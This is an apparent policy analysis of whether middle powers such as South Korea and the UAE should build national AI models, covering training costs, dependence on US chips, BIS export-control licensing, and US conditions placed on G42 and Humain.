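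That supports the third premise for advanced cyber defence but adds little to the case for a national model. The Korean and Emirati models score far below the best Chinese open-weight ones on general benchmarks, so if Kimi K3 is too weak for that work, they almost certainly are too. For ordinary work, where Kimi K3 is strong enough, a stored copy of it is the better fallback.

A stored copy of a model needs hardware to run on. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $18 million at the price per chip that South Korea has budgeted for its newest hardware. A government can easily afford that for its most important services, but 64 chips would not be enough to serve a whole economy.

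The copy would also become outdated. If Chinese and American developers stopped publishing weights, a national developer would eventually overtake the last model they released. Upstage was less than sixteen months behind the frontier on one measure in August, so at that pace it might need a year or more to do so. It might take longer, because Korean teams also learn from what foreign developers publish. A domestic pre-training team would therefore help in a long interruption but do little in the first months.

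### What a useful model costs

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a model good enough for important public applications, though not equal to frontier models, for $8 million to $14 million on Nvidia H100s or $19 million to $32 million on older A100s. A middle-income country could pay for this even if experiments and salaries tripled the cost.

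Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's finding that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a single run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They conclude that no state besides the United States and China is on a credible path to developing frontier models independently.

The cost of computing may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. At 40 percent of a B200's advertised speed, that many operations would take:

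10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (2.2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 operations per second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ chip-hours

The Korean ministry's rental estimate works out at about $6.85 per chip-hour, so the run would cost roughly $220 million. South Korea's planned 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) would cover about 16 such runs. Bae's claim on 16 July that about 10,000 GPUs would let Korean developers match Mythos is therefore plausible as far as hardware goes, unless Mythos took much more. He admitted the same month that the existing contest could not produce such a model, according to 헤럴드경제's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 '독파모'…프런티어 AI 개편 논란* (2026). By then the government had spent more than 200 billion won (about $150 million) on the contest.

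But a Korean team would first have to find the methods Anthropic used to get its results from that computing power. The state would also have to keep paying, because a one-time grant can fund one good attempt at the frontier but can't keep a country there. If costs did keep growing 3.5-fold a year, the same run would cost $2.7 billion two years later, which is most of the Korean fund.

### Whether it reduces dependence

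The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, argues that its efforts to move away from Chinese technology deepened its reliance on Washington. The UAE did gain some bargaining power by hosting American computers and investing in American firms. Woodward and Rogoyski report a similar pattern elsewhere. About 70 percent of the state-backed projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Brookings (2026) likewise concludes that no country can fully separate itself from the international research and supply chains behind AI.

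Defenders of national models can answer that renting a foreign model is a much worse kind of dependence than importing chips. A country can lose a rented model in an afternoon, as South Korea did, but if it runs its own model on imported chips, it can keep using both after the exporter stops selling. It then has perhaps a few years to find a substitute before the chips wear out or become obsolete. This is a good answer, but it applies equally to a downloaded Chinese or American model running on the same chips.

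The fifth premise therefore depends on what the domestic model adds to a stored one. Suppose South Korea's 4.7 trillion won buys three years of protection and a serious cut-off happens once every five years on average. To pay for itself as insurance, the model would have to prevent this much loss each time:

4.7 trillion won ÷ 3 years ÷ 0.2 cut-offs per year ≈ 7.8 trillion won ($5.8 billion)

That loss is in addition to whatever a stored open-weight model would prevent. Losing two models for nineteen days would hardly cost that much, but a year without any American model might. The estimate slightly understates the project's value because it leaves out the skills and ordinary business the project would bring in years without a disruption. Governments have committed billions to sovereign AI, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its economic costs among the questions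 that still need study.

### Which arguments need a frontier model

Politicians tend to give all the reasons for a national model together, but most of those reasons, considered separately, support a cheaper option. The costs below combine Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates with those for Brazil and Mexico.

| Reason | The least that would meet it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep public services running after a cut-off | An open-weight model on domestic servers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
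| Keep sensitive data away from foreign operators | The same servers | Included above |
| Serve a neglected language | An open-weight model adapted to it | Under $10 million per model |
| Prepare for an end to open-weight releases | A team that trains smaller models from scratch | $8–14 million per training run, plus salaries and experiments |
| Find software flaws as quickly as the best-equipped attackers | A frontier model, or assured access to one | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and rising |

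Bae also argues for the frontier on economic grounds, because he expects the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without it to grow much wider. But a country that can still rent the best models may get most of the benefit without owning one. His argument therefore holds only if the owners keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to friendly countries, which seemed far-fetched until June 2026.

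Models behind the frontier are still useful. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that all sovereign models trained from scratch lag far behind the frontier, but notes that Ticino's version of Apertus translates better than Meta's Llama Scout. From-scratch models now make up about 40 percent of the model projects it tracks, the highest share so far, because more governments fear being cut off from foreign AI. About two-thirds of these from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, so they offer little protection against losing access to a frontier model like Mythos.

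### Adoption, hosting and bargaining

The most common objection is that governments would do more good by spending the money on using AI. CSET argues that rapid adoption can matter more than sovereignty for countries behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Tony Blair Institute expects states to fall behind mainly because they fail to use the AI available to them. For most ministries this is surely right, since a national model offers no protection if no one uses it. But the more a country uses foreign models, the more losing access to them would hurt it, so a government that takes this advice also has more need of a fallback.

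Computers for running models would complement a national model. Britain has committed £2 billion to expand its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts. A single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much, and Britain is not trying to match that scale. British firms are using Isambard-AI to build an open-weight national model due in late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that governments keep copies of model weights on such machines and regularly practise switching to them.

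Another option is to bargain for access. Lim Jong-in of Korea University told Nam that it would be extremely difficult for the national project to replace the leading models, and that it should serve mainly to develop the domestic industry. He would use South Korea's strength in chip manufacturing to make the country a partner that Washington trusts. Few other countries have anything comparable to offer, and South Korea's chip industry did not prevent it from losing access on 12 June.

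Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to seek formal guarantees, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. CNAS urges Washington to make access more predictable in its own interest, because fear of a cut-off drives governments to build alternatives. Such promises would help, but a government that decides its security is at stake may break them. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, because the Americans could deny it GPS in a crisis.

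### A joint effort by middle powers

Galileo was also a shared project, and pooling resources is the most natural reply to the objection that one country cannot afford frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 100,000-chip cluster, costing $3 billion to $5 billion, as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026. South Korea plans to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's latest chips, and Japan's Noetra about 27,500. Together they would have about 37,500, well short of 100,000, though these chips are faster than most now in use. One of the EU's planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in the United States, already has about 550,000.

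President Lee wants partnerships among equals with other middle powers. The Korean government plans to launch a public chatbot and assistant in 2026, and he hopes to build these partnerships on it once it works in more languages. Bae says many countries in Europe, the Middle East and Southeast Asia would rather work with South Korea than with the United States or China, because South Korea treats them as equals. He adds that web data alone is not enough for languages such as Mongolian, so partners would have to contribute their own data. This would spread useful local-language models, but it would not give the partners a frontier model, and a Korean service would still be foreign to them.

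The supercomputer that G42 is to install in India raises the same problem. The UAE pays, and the data stay in India under Indian rules. Joshi considers it a good example of "managed interdependence", in which countries accept some reliance on others but spread it among several partners. G42 is reportedly planning a network of such sites that it would build, own and operate for governments. Those governments would rely on Abu Dhabi to keep their sites running.

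A joint model could avoid this if every member received a complete copy of the weights and had enough chips to run it, so that no partner could switch it off. The members would still have to agree on where to train it, whose languages to favour and who may use its hacking abilities. They would also have to agree quickly, because a frontier model can fall behind within months, while navigation satellites stay useful for many years. Governments that took two years to settle the terms would have to start again with a more expensive model.

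## Dependence on US chips and how export licensing works

Partners in a joint model would also need chips, which they would have to buy from the same few American companies. The state-backed developers described so far trained their main models on American-designed processors, nearly always Nvidia's. The US government can therefore slow any of these programmes by withholding export licences, though most currently don't need one.

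### What the programmes run on

| Programme | Chips | Number |
|---|---|---|
| TII (UAE) | Nvidia A100, rented from Amazon | Up to 4,096 for Falcon-180B |
| MBZUAI (UAE) | Nvidia H200 | Unpublished |
| G42 (UAE) | Cerebras for the Jais models, Nvidia at the Stargate site | About 80,000 in Stargate's first 200 megawatts (estimate) |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm | 18,000 Nvidia GB300s in the first phase announced in 2025 |
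| South Korea's contest | Nvidia B200 | About 3,000 |
| South Korea's frontier programme | Nvidia Vera Rubin | 10,000 planned |
| ABCI (Japan) | Nvidia H200 | About 6,100 |
| Noetra (Japan) | Nvidia Rubin | About 27,500 planned |
| India's shared pool | Mostly Nvidia | More than 38,000 |
| Alps (Switzerland) | Nvidia GH200 | 10,752 |
| Mistral (France) | Nvidia Grace Blackwell | 4,000 for Large 4 |

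G42 and Humain have spread their orders over several suppliers, which helps if Nvidia runs short or raises its prices. It does little to reduce their exposure to US export controls, because Cerebras, AMD and Qualcomm are American too and need the same licences.

South Korea has the largest supply agreement. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to provide more than 260,000 chips to the science ministry and four business groups. TechInformed puts the ministry's share at more than 50,000, with similar numbers for Samsung, SK and Hyundai and over 60,000 for Naver. Naver Cloud, which the ministry dropped from its contest three months later, would therefore get more chips than the ministry. These figures are approximate, and IT-Online describes the ministry's share as "as many as" 50,000, with a first wave of 13,000. Even the first wave is more than four times what the contest's three teams now share.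 Nvidia did not disclose the financial terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea's Biggest Companies* (2025). NVIDIA (2025) also announced that it was working on Korean language models with all five of the contest's original teams.

Korean and Japanese companies also design AI chips. FuriosaAI and Rebellions are the best-known Korean designers, and in 2025 LG approved FuriosaAI's chip for running its EXAONE models. In Japan, Preferred Networks designs the MN-Core series. So far the Korean chips mainly run models that have already been trained. Training is harder to move away from Nvidia because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and most engineers know Nvidia's software best.

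### Why US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its control list has an entry for AI chips and another for the servers containing them, and BIS calls both "advanced computing items". It rates a chip by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

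Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The strictest controls start at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. Every Nvidia chip in the table above exceeds 4,800, though the A100 does so only slightly, at about 5,000.

Nvidia designs these chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and many reach buyers without passing through the United States. BIS can still regulate them under the foreign direct product rule. *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, explains that the rule covers foreign-made goods if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or if the plant's major equipment is itself a product of such technology. All the leading chip factories depend on American design software and machines.

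That includes Samsung's factories, so a fast enough AI chip designed by a Korean company and made by Samsung in South Korea could fall under the rule too. A programme that used only such chips would not depend on Nvidia, but it would probably still be subject to BIS export controls.

A January 2025 rule also affects designers by requiring manufacturers to check what they are making. A factory must treat a large, advanced chip as a controlled AI chip unless an approved designer or packaging company vouches for its performance. Approved designers must be in Taiwan or a country with close ties to the United States, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. South Korea and Japan qualify.

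### Licences, exceptions and checks

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the use. BIS sorts destinations into overlapping groups. Group A contains countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls. Group D contains countries that raise US concerns, with separate columns for national security (D:1), nuclear, chemical and biological, missile technology (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5). China is in D:5. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* puts South Korea, Japan and India in group A and not in group D, while Saudi Arabia is in group D.

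A licence is permission for a particular export to a particular recipient. The Commerce Department reviews each application with the departments of Defense, Energy and State, and must decide it or refer it to the president within 90 days of registering it. The rules usually set a starting point for the review. For a country under an arms embargo, the starting point is a presumption of denial, which the applicant must overcome with evidence.

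A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations to ship without applying for a licence. The exporter must meet all its conditions and keep records, and can face penalties for misusing it. An end-use check is a visit by US officials, before or after delivery, to see whether the recipient exists, has the goods and uses them as it declared. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American goods.

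### From the 2023 extension to the diffusion rule

BIS first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were both in D:4, a group meant to limit the spread of missiles, so they needed licences for Nvidia's best chips. The 2023 rules also covered companies anywhere that had their headquarters or a parent in an arms-embargoed country. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* pointed out that BIS had not defined "headquartered in".

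In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration went much further. Its AI diffusion rule introduced a licence requirement for the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies, including South Korea, Japan and France, were exempt from most of it. Arms-embargoed countries stayed under a presumption of denial. Everyone else, including India, Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf states, got a national allocation of about 50,000 H100-equivalents. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the allocation in newer chips was:

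50,000 × 15,800 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 22,000 B200s

South Korea's agreement with Nvidia is for about twelve times that number. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate in Abu Dhabi would have required more than three times the UAE's allocation.

Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents, did not count toward the cap. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) also describes two kinds of advance approval that let data-centre operators get around it. One let a trusted American or allied company build in many countries, as long as it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. The other let a local company build, but only up to a set size. A Gulf state could therefore have hosted large American data centres more easily than built its own.

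The diffusion rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more to many destinations. This included some weights that foreign developers produced abroad on American chips. Open-weight models were exempt. South Korea's planned 10,000 Vera Rubin chips could exceed 10²⁶ operations in six months. If the rule had survived and the Koreans had kept the resulting model closed, the US government could have claimed authority over where they exported it.

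Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" (quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*). The administration promised a simpler replacement and meanwhile negotiated deals with individual governments, starting with those in the Gulf.

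### Eighteen months of a rule on paper

BIS did not formally repeal the diffusion rule, so the regulations still required a licence for advanced computing items almost everywhere. BIS enforced the requirement only for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and for companies with headquarters or parents in D:5 countries or Macau. In May 2026 exporters were still asking whether the requirement for those companies applied outside the restricted countries, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. A GAO decision about the non-enforcement policy had added to the confusion, according to Holland & Knight (2026), although GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

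A possible replacement emerged early in 2026, but the government withdrew it in March. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes a draft that tied the licensing process to the planned size of a data centre, with a bottom tier for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, and would have required investments from foreign companies. An American official told Reuters that the rule had never got beyond an early draft.

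The repeal came on 19 November 2026 in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restores the older licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, and drops the controls on model weights. It also requires licences for chips going to data centres that sell a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, and for almost all shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users.

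### Where each country stands

The table shows what an ordinary domestic buyer of top AI chips faced in early December 2026. The last column concerns Pax Silica, a US-led supply chain coalition.

| Country | Under the diffusion rule | Licence needed now? | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No cap | No | Founding signatory |
| Japan | No cap | No | Founding signatory |
| India | Cap | No | Member |
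| UAE | Cap | Yes, except for government agencies and named companies | Member |
| Saudi Arabia | Cap | Yes | Not among the members named in June 2026 |
| Singapore | Cap | Yes, except for American-owned recipients | Founding signatory |

Buyers in France and Switzerland do not need a licence now either. In all of these countries a buyer with a Chinese parent does.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a BIS rule published in the Federal Register, took effect on 10 July 2026. It moved the UAE out of group D and into the part of group A that includes Japan and most US allies in Europe, but kept a special licence requirement for AI chips. Government agencies, eight American companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are exempt from that requirement, though the exemption for G42 and Core42 ends in April 2027 unless BIS extends it. BIS announced no change to these terms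 in its summary of the November rule.

The exemption excludes state-owned corporations and organisations that work for government agencies under contracts or grants, so it may not cover some of the UAE's model developers. TII belongs to a government council and could count as an agency. The status of MBZUAI, a university that depends on government funding, is less clear. MBZUAI can apply to join the list or have its supplier apply for a licence. It could also rent computing power, because BIS has said since 2009 that providing this remotely is not in itself an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The November exception concerns Chinese customers.

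### Selling complete systems

While BIS restricts some exports, the rest of the administration is trying to increase them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans and diplomatic help. The programme is meant to get other countries to build on American technology before they build on China's.

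A country that buys the whole package gets an American model along with the chips, which leaves less room for a domestic model. A government that wants its own model would do better to buy only the hardware, as most of the programmes in the first table have roughly done.

Pax Silica covers more of the supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip-making and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts seven founding signatories in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. A separate document on access to AI had 35 signatories. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names India and the UAE among the countries that joined after the launch. The founding declaration is non-binding (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*), so signing it does not entitle a country to chips.

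### Whether easy access is independence

Singapore signed that declaration in December 2025. Eleven months later, BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences. The rule took effect on the day it was published, though the public can comment on it until January 2027. BIS can add other countries when the commerce secretary designates them, and says it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. AI Singapore, which builds the SEA-LION models, did nothing to prompt the listing, but its suppliers may now need a licence for new chips they bring into the country.

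South Korea and Japan have more leverage because the United States needs them too. GAO lists both among the few suppliers of certain materials, equipment and production steps for advanced chips, and Nvidia depends on Korean companies for much of its memory. Cutting either country off would hurt American chipmakers within months. India has much less leverage, and its licence-free access depends mostly on Washington's goodwill and desire to sell there.

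A country whose chip deliveries stopped would quickly fall behind in training large models. If the computing power of the largest training runs grows as fast as their cost has, about 3.5-fold a year, a country that could match those runs today would manage only a twelfth of the largest run after two years without new chips. American control also continues after delivery. Owners, including foreign governments, may need a new licence to resell the chips, move them abroad or rent them to a different kind of customer.

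Countries with easy access to US chips therefore still depend on the United States, although Seoul and Tokyo can probably count on that access for a few years. The Emirati government doesn't claim to be independent. Almheiri (2026), writing as the country's commercial attaché in Washington, says in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the UAE is "all in on the United States" for AI. Abu Dhabi seems to have decided that a very large supply of chips is worth more than the freedom to buy from anyone, and G42 has accepted American conditions on how it runs its data centres in order to get those chips.

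## The conditions the US has set for Gulf developers

The US has added conditions since 2024 but published only some of them. Most apply to G42, though Humain and a Saudi university have accepted separate terms. The US was first concerned with whose equipment G42 used, but by July 2026 it wanted G42 itself to become an American company.

### Huawei equipment and Microsoft's investment

G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its operations and moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. TNW reports that Microsoft got the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Microsoft described the deal as the first of its kind, because a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed it.

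Under the deal, Microsoft is G42's inspector as well as its shareholder and supplier. Microsoft understands the technology and has a lot to lose in Washington if it overlooks a breach. But it also earns money from G42's cloud use, and reporting a serious problem would lower the value of its stake.

In return, G42 got capital and a powerful American ally, with no published end date. The UAE still needed licences to import Nvidia's best chips.

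### The framework of May 2025

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. The framework permits up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year, according to TNW. The UAE committed to "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure, a promise it has since reaffirmed, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

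BIS did not define "matching". If the UAE must spend a dollar in the US for every dollar it spends on the Abu Dhabi campus, the sum is large but affordable. TNW puts the cost of the 1-gigawatt Stargate site at $30 billion. At that rate, all 5 gigawatts of the campus would cost $150 billion, and matching that in the US would equal about a tenth of the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest there. The Emirati foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said in July 2026 that the country was ahead of schedule on that pledge.

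The framework promised access but did not remove the need for licences. G42 waited another six months for approval, which the Commerce Department announced in November.

### The licences of November 2025

The US Commerce Department approved Nvidia chip sales to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025, according to Pietsch (2025) in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but gives no details. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still "engaging" with the companies about these requirements, so it may not have settled them when it announced the sales.

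According to Hawkins's *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, people familiar with the approvals would not describe the security conditions either. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing them as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. Other buyers would then know what to build, and outsiders could judge how strict the conditions are. Commerce did not say how long the approvals last, but BIS licences normally run for four years.

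Even the number of chips is ambiguous. A GB300 is strictly a module with one ordinary processor and two GPUs, so each company may have received approval for 35,000 GPUs or for 70,000. The higher number fits better with G42's expectation that the first deliveries would fill Stargate's first 200 megawatts, or about 80,000 GPUs. But the lower number is already large. At the speed assumed earlier for Mistral's chips, six months of work comes to:

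35,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, under a fifth of this total. So by late 2025, the US was relying on conditions about how G42 and Humain guard and use their hardware to keep them from frontier-scale training, and no longer on limits to the hardware itself.

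### G42's monitoring system

G42 responded to those conditions with its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of physical, staff and software controls for data centres that hold US chips. G42 says the US and UAE governments guided its design. The controls follow principles from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalogue of security measures for its information systems.

Guards, locks and software limit who can enter the building and use the machines, and G42 screens staff before authorising them. The system logs activity continuously. G42 keeps regulated chips separate from the rest of its operations so that a break-in elsewhere in the company does not give direct access to them.

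One of two additions G42 plans is a "common operating picture", a military term for a single shared view of a situation. It would continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and what G42 has authorised them to do. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build it. American policymakers could use it to confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules. Helberg called the system "unprecedented" and thought other members of Pax Silica might adopt it.

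G42 did not explain in its announcement how it would check locations. One known method is to send the chip a challenge that requires a secret key stored in its hardware, and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, more than 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, would need at least 60 milliseconds. The test would detect a chip that had been moved to Shanghai, but not a user in Shanghai accessing a chip in Abu Dhabi over the internet.

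The other addition, cryptographic tracking, is meant to address how the chips are used. G42 wants to track how its clusters work at "token level", but does not say whether a token is a piece of text or a digital credential. Such systems usually sign each record with a secret key and link it to the previous one, so that nobody can change or delete a record unnoticed. Reliable records would show which account used the chips and for how long, but G42 can learn who is behind the account only by checking its customers.

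| Part of the system | What it should prevent or reveal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and software access control | Outsiders reaching the chips | Reported as operating |
| Staff screening | Employees letting someone in | Reported as operating |
| Logging and monitoring | Unauthorised use | Reported as operating |
| Separation from other systems | Intruders arriving through the rest of the company | Reported as operating |
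| Common operating picture with location checks | Moved or misused chips | Announced |
| Cryptographic tracking | Altered records of use | Announced |

TNW's headline has G42 already letting Washington watch its data centres, which goes further than G42's own announcement of what it intends to build.

The evidence for the parts in operation comes mainly from people who helped create them. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, describes the environment as validated by the US government and cited by BIS as a model for future licence conditions. The firm discloses that its team helped design and implement the environment while working at another company.

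Its examples of success are also weak evidence that the controls work. It credits the system with G42's Arabic model Jais 2 and with Med42, a medical model, but the announcement it cites for Med42 dates from October 2023, six months before Microsoft invested. The firm also cites a G42 cluster in Buffalo, New York, which needs no export licence because it is in the US. These examples show that G42 can build models and run large computers, but an independent audit of the UAE sites would be much better evidence.

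### What the July 2026 rule grants

The US rewarded the UAE for much more than AI security in the rule that took effect on 10 July 2026. BIS cited the country's status as a major defence partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the US military operation against Iran. Besides improving the terms for chips, the rule lifts restrictions on American support for Emirati drone programmes and makes it easier to ship certain satellites and military equipment.

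For AI chips, the text in the Federal Register treats each group of buyers differently:

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| State-owned corporations, contractors and grantees | No, unless BIS approves them individually | – |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | None |
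| MGX | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | None |

G42's and Core42's approval lasts 270 days, while the approvals for government agencies and American companies have no expiry date. TNW's argument that each Emirati concession has secured a permission with an expiry date is therefore true only of the first approval. The American companies can also use a general licence exception to receive items such as thermal cameras for securing their data centres, but G42 and Core42 cannot.

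Licence-free delivery requires approval for the final recipient and all end users, but not for the purchaser. MGX could therefore apparently pay for chips that go to G42 or Oracle without asking BIS, and would need the promised favourable review only for chips it received itself. BIS made that promise in one sentence of the rule's explanatory text, not in the regulation itself, and gave no criteria for it. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the decision and wanted the commerce secretary to testify about it.

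Another company can ask BIS to add it to the list. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which help review ordinary licence applications, have no guaranteed role. This makes the process faster, but the two departments may not get to raise technical or military objections.

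The published rule attaches no security or reporting requirements to G42's licence-free chips. G42 has promised to run advanced US chips inside its Regulated Technology Environment, and unpublished agreements may oblige it to. But the November 2025 conditions were part of a licence that BIS could enforce directly, and it is unclear what replaced them for later deliveries. The April deadline partly makes up for this, because G42 must keep BIS satisfied to retain its approval.

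Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, takes a more positive view of the change. In *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), he dismisses some commentary on it as inaccurate. His view is reasonable if easier access encourages the UAE to protect its relationship with the US.

Approval also does not override BIS's separate controls on particular users and uses. One of these is the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. A B200 has a rating of about 36,000, so:

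12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

Although G42 is approved, a supplier would need a licence to provide it with chips if the supplier knew they would serve Chinese companies above that threshold. G42 would also need a licence if it later started such a service. The threshold is less than 1 percent of the 35,000 chips approved in November 2025.

### Where TII and MBZUAI fall

BIS did not name TII or MBZUAI. TII has the stronger claim to an exemption, through its parent council. But the council belongs to Abu Dhabi, and the rule covers "government agencies of the UAE" without specifying whether an agency of one emirate qualifies. If such an agency does, TII probably would too, unless BIS treated TII as a state-owned corporation.

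MBZUAI probably falls outside the exemption. A university that depends on government funding looks more like a grantee than an agency, and BIS expressly excluded grantees. This is awkward because MBZUAI now trains larger models than TII does.

Both institutions can keep working by renting computing power from an approved company. If G42's approval ended in April, they could still rent from Amazon or Microsoft, whose approvals have no end date. MBZUAI could also apply for its own approval, but BIS would consider its record and ability to comply, and a university may find it harder than a company to restrict what researchers do with its computers.

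The rule therefore strengthens companies that own data centres relative to those that train models in them. An Emirati developer that rents from Core42 depends on a state-linked company with a temporary permit. Renting from Amazon gives the developer a safer supply of chips but leaves an American company in control of the computers.

### The demand for American ownership

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to BIS to stay on the list. BIS did not define the phrase. It could refer to the owners' nationality, the headquarters' location or the place of incorporation, and these would have very different consequences for Abu Dhabi.

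Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report on 15 July that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors. Bloomberg later reported exploratory talks about a majority stake, according to TNW. Another option was setting up a new vehicle in the US. G42 had not made a final decision, and its representative would not comment on the talks. The company had apparently not announced a sale by early December.

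Selling a majority stake in G42 to an American owner would presumably satisfy BIS, but Abu Dhabi would lose formal control of its main AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser, could hardly direct G42 as he does now if an American parent could outvote him. A new US company might let Emiratis keep more control, but BIS could refuse to treat it as American if the same people ran it.

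BIS can change its list of approved companies at any time, so TNW overstates the advantage of ownership when it calls it the only structure that does not need renewing. G42 can also stay Emirati and apply again. BIS has 30 days to decide and another five to notify the applicant, so G42 would have to apply by about 2 March to be sure of an answer before its approval ends. BIS could also extend the approval on its own initiative.

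If it did neither, G42 would need a licence for each new delivery but could keep the chips it already had. OpenAI and Oracle could still receive chips themselves for Stargate. The deadline is therefore a greater threat to G42's own growth than to American use of the campus.

### Humain and KAUST

Saudi Arabia got no equivalent of the July rule, so Humain needs permission for every advanced chip it imports. American companies have no general exemption there either. The new Saudi data centre for Elon Musk's xAI needs licences that the company would not need in the UAE.

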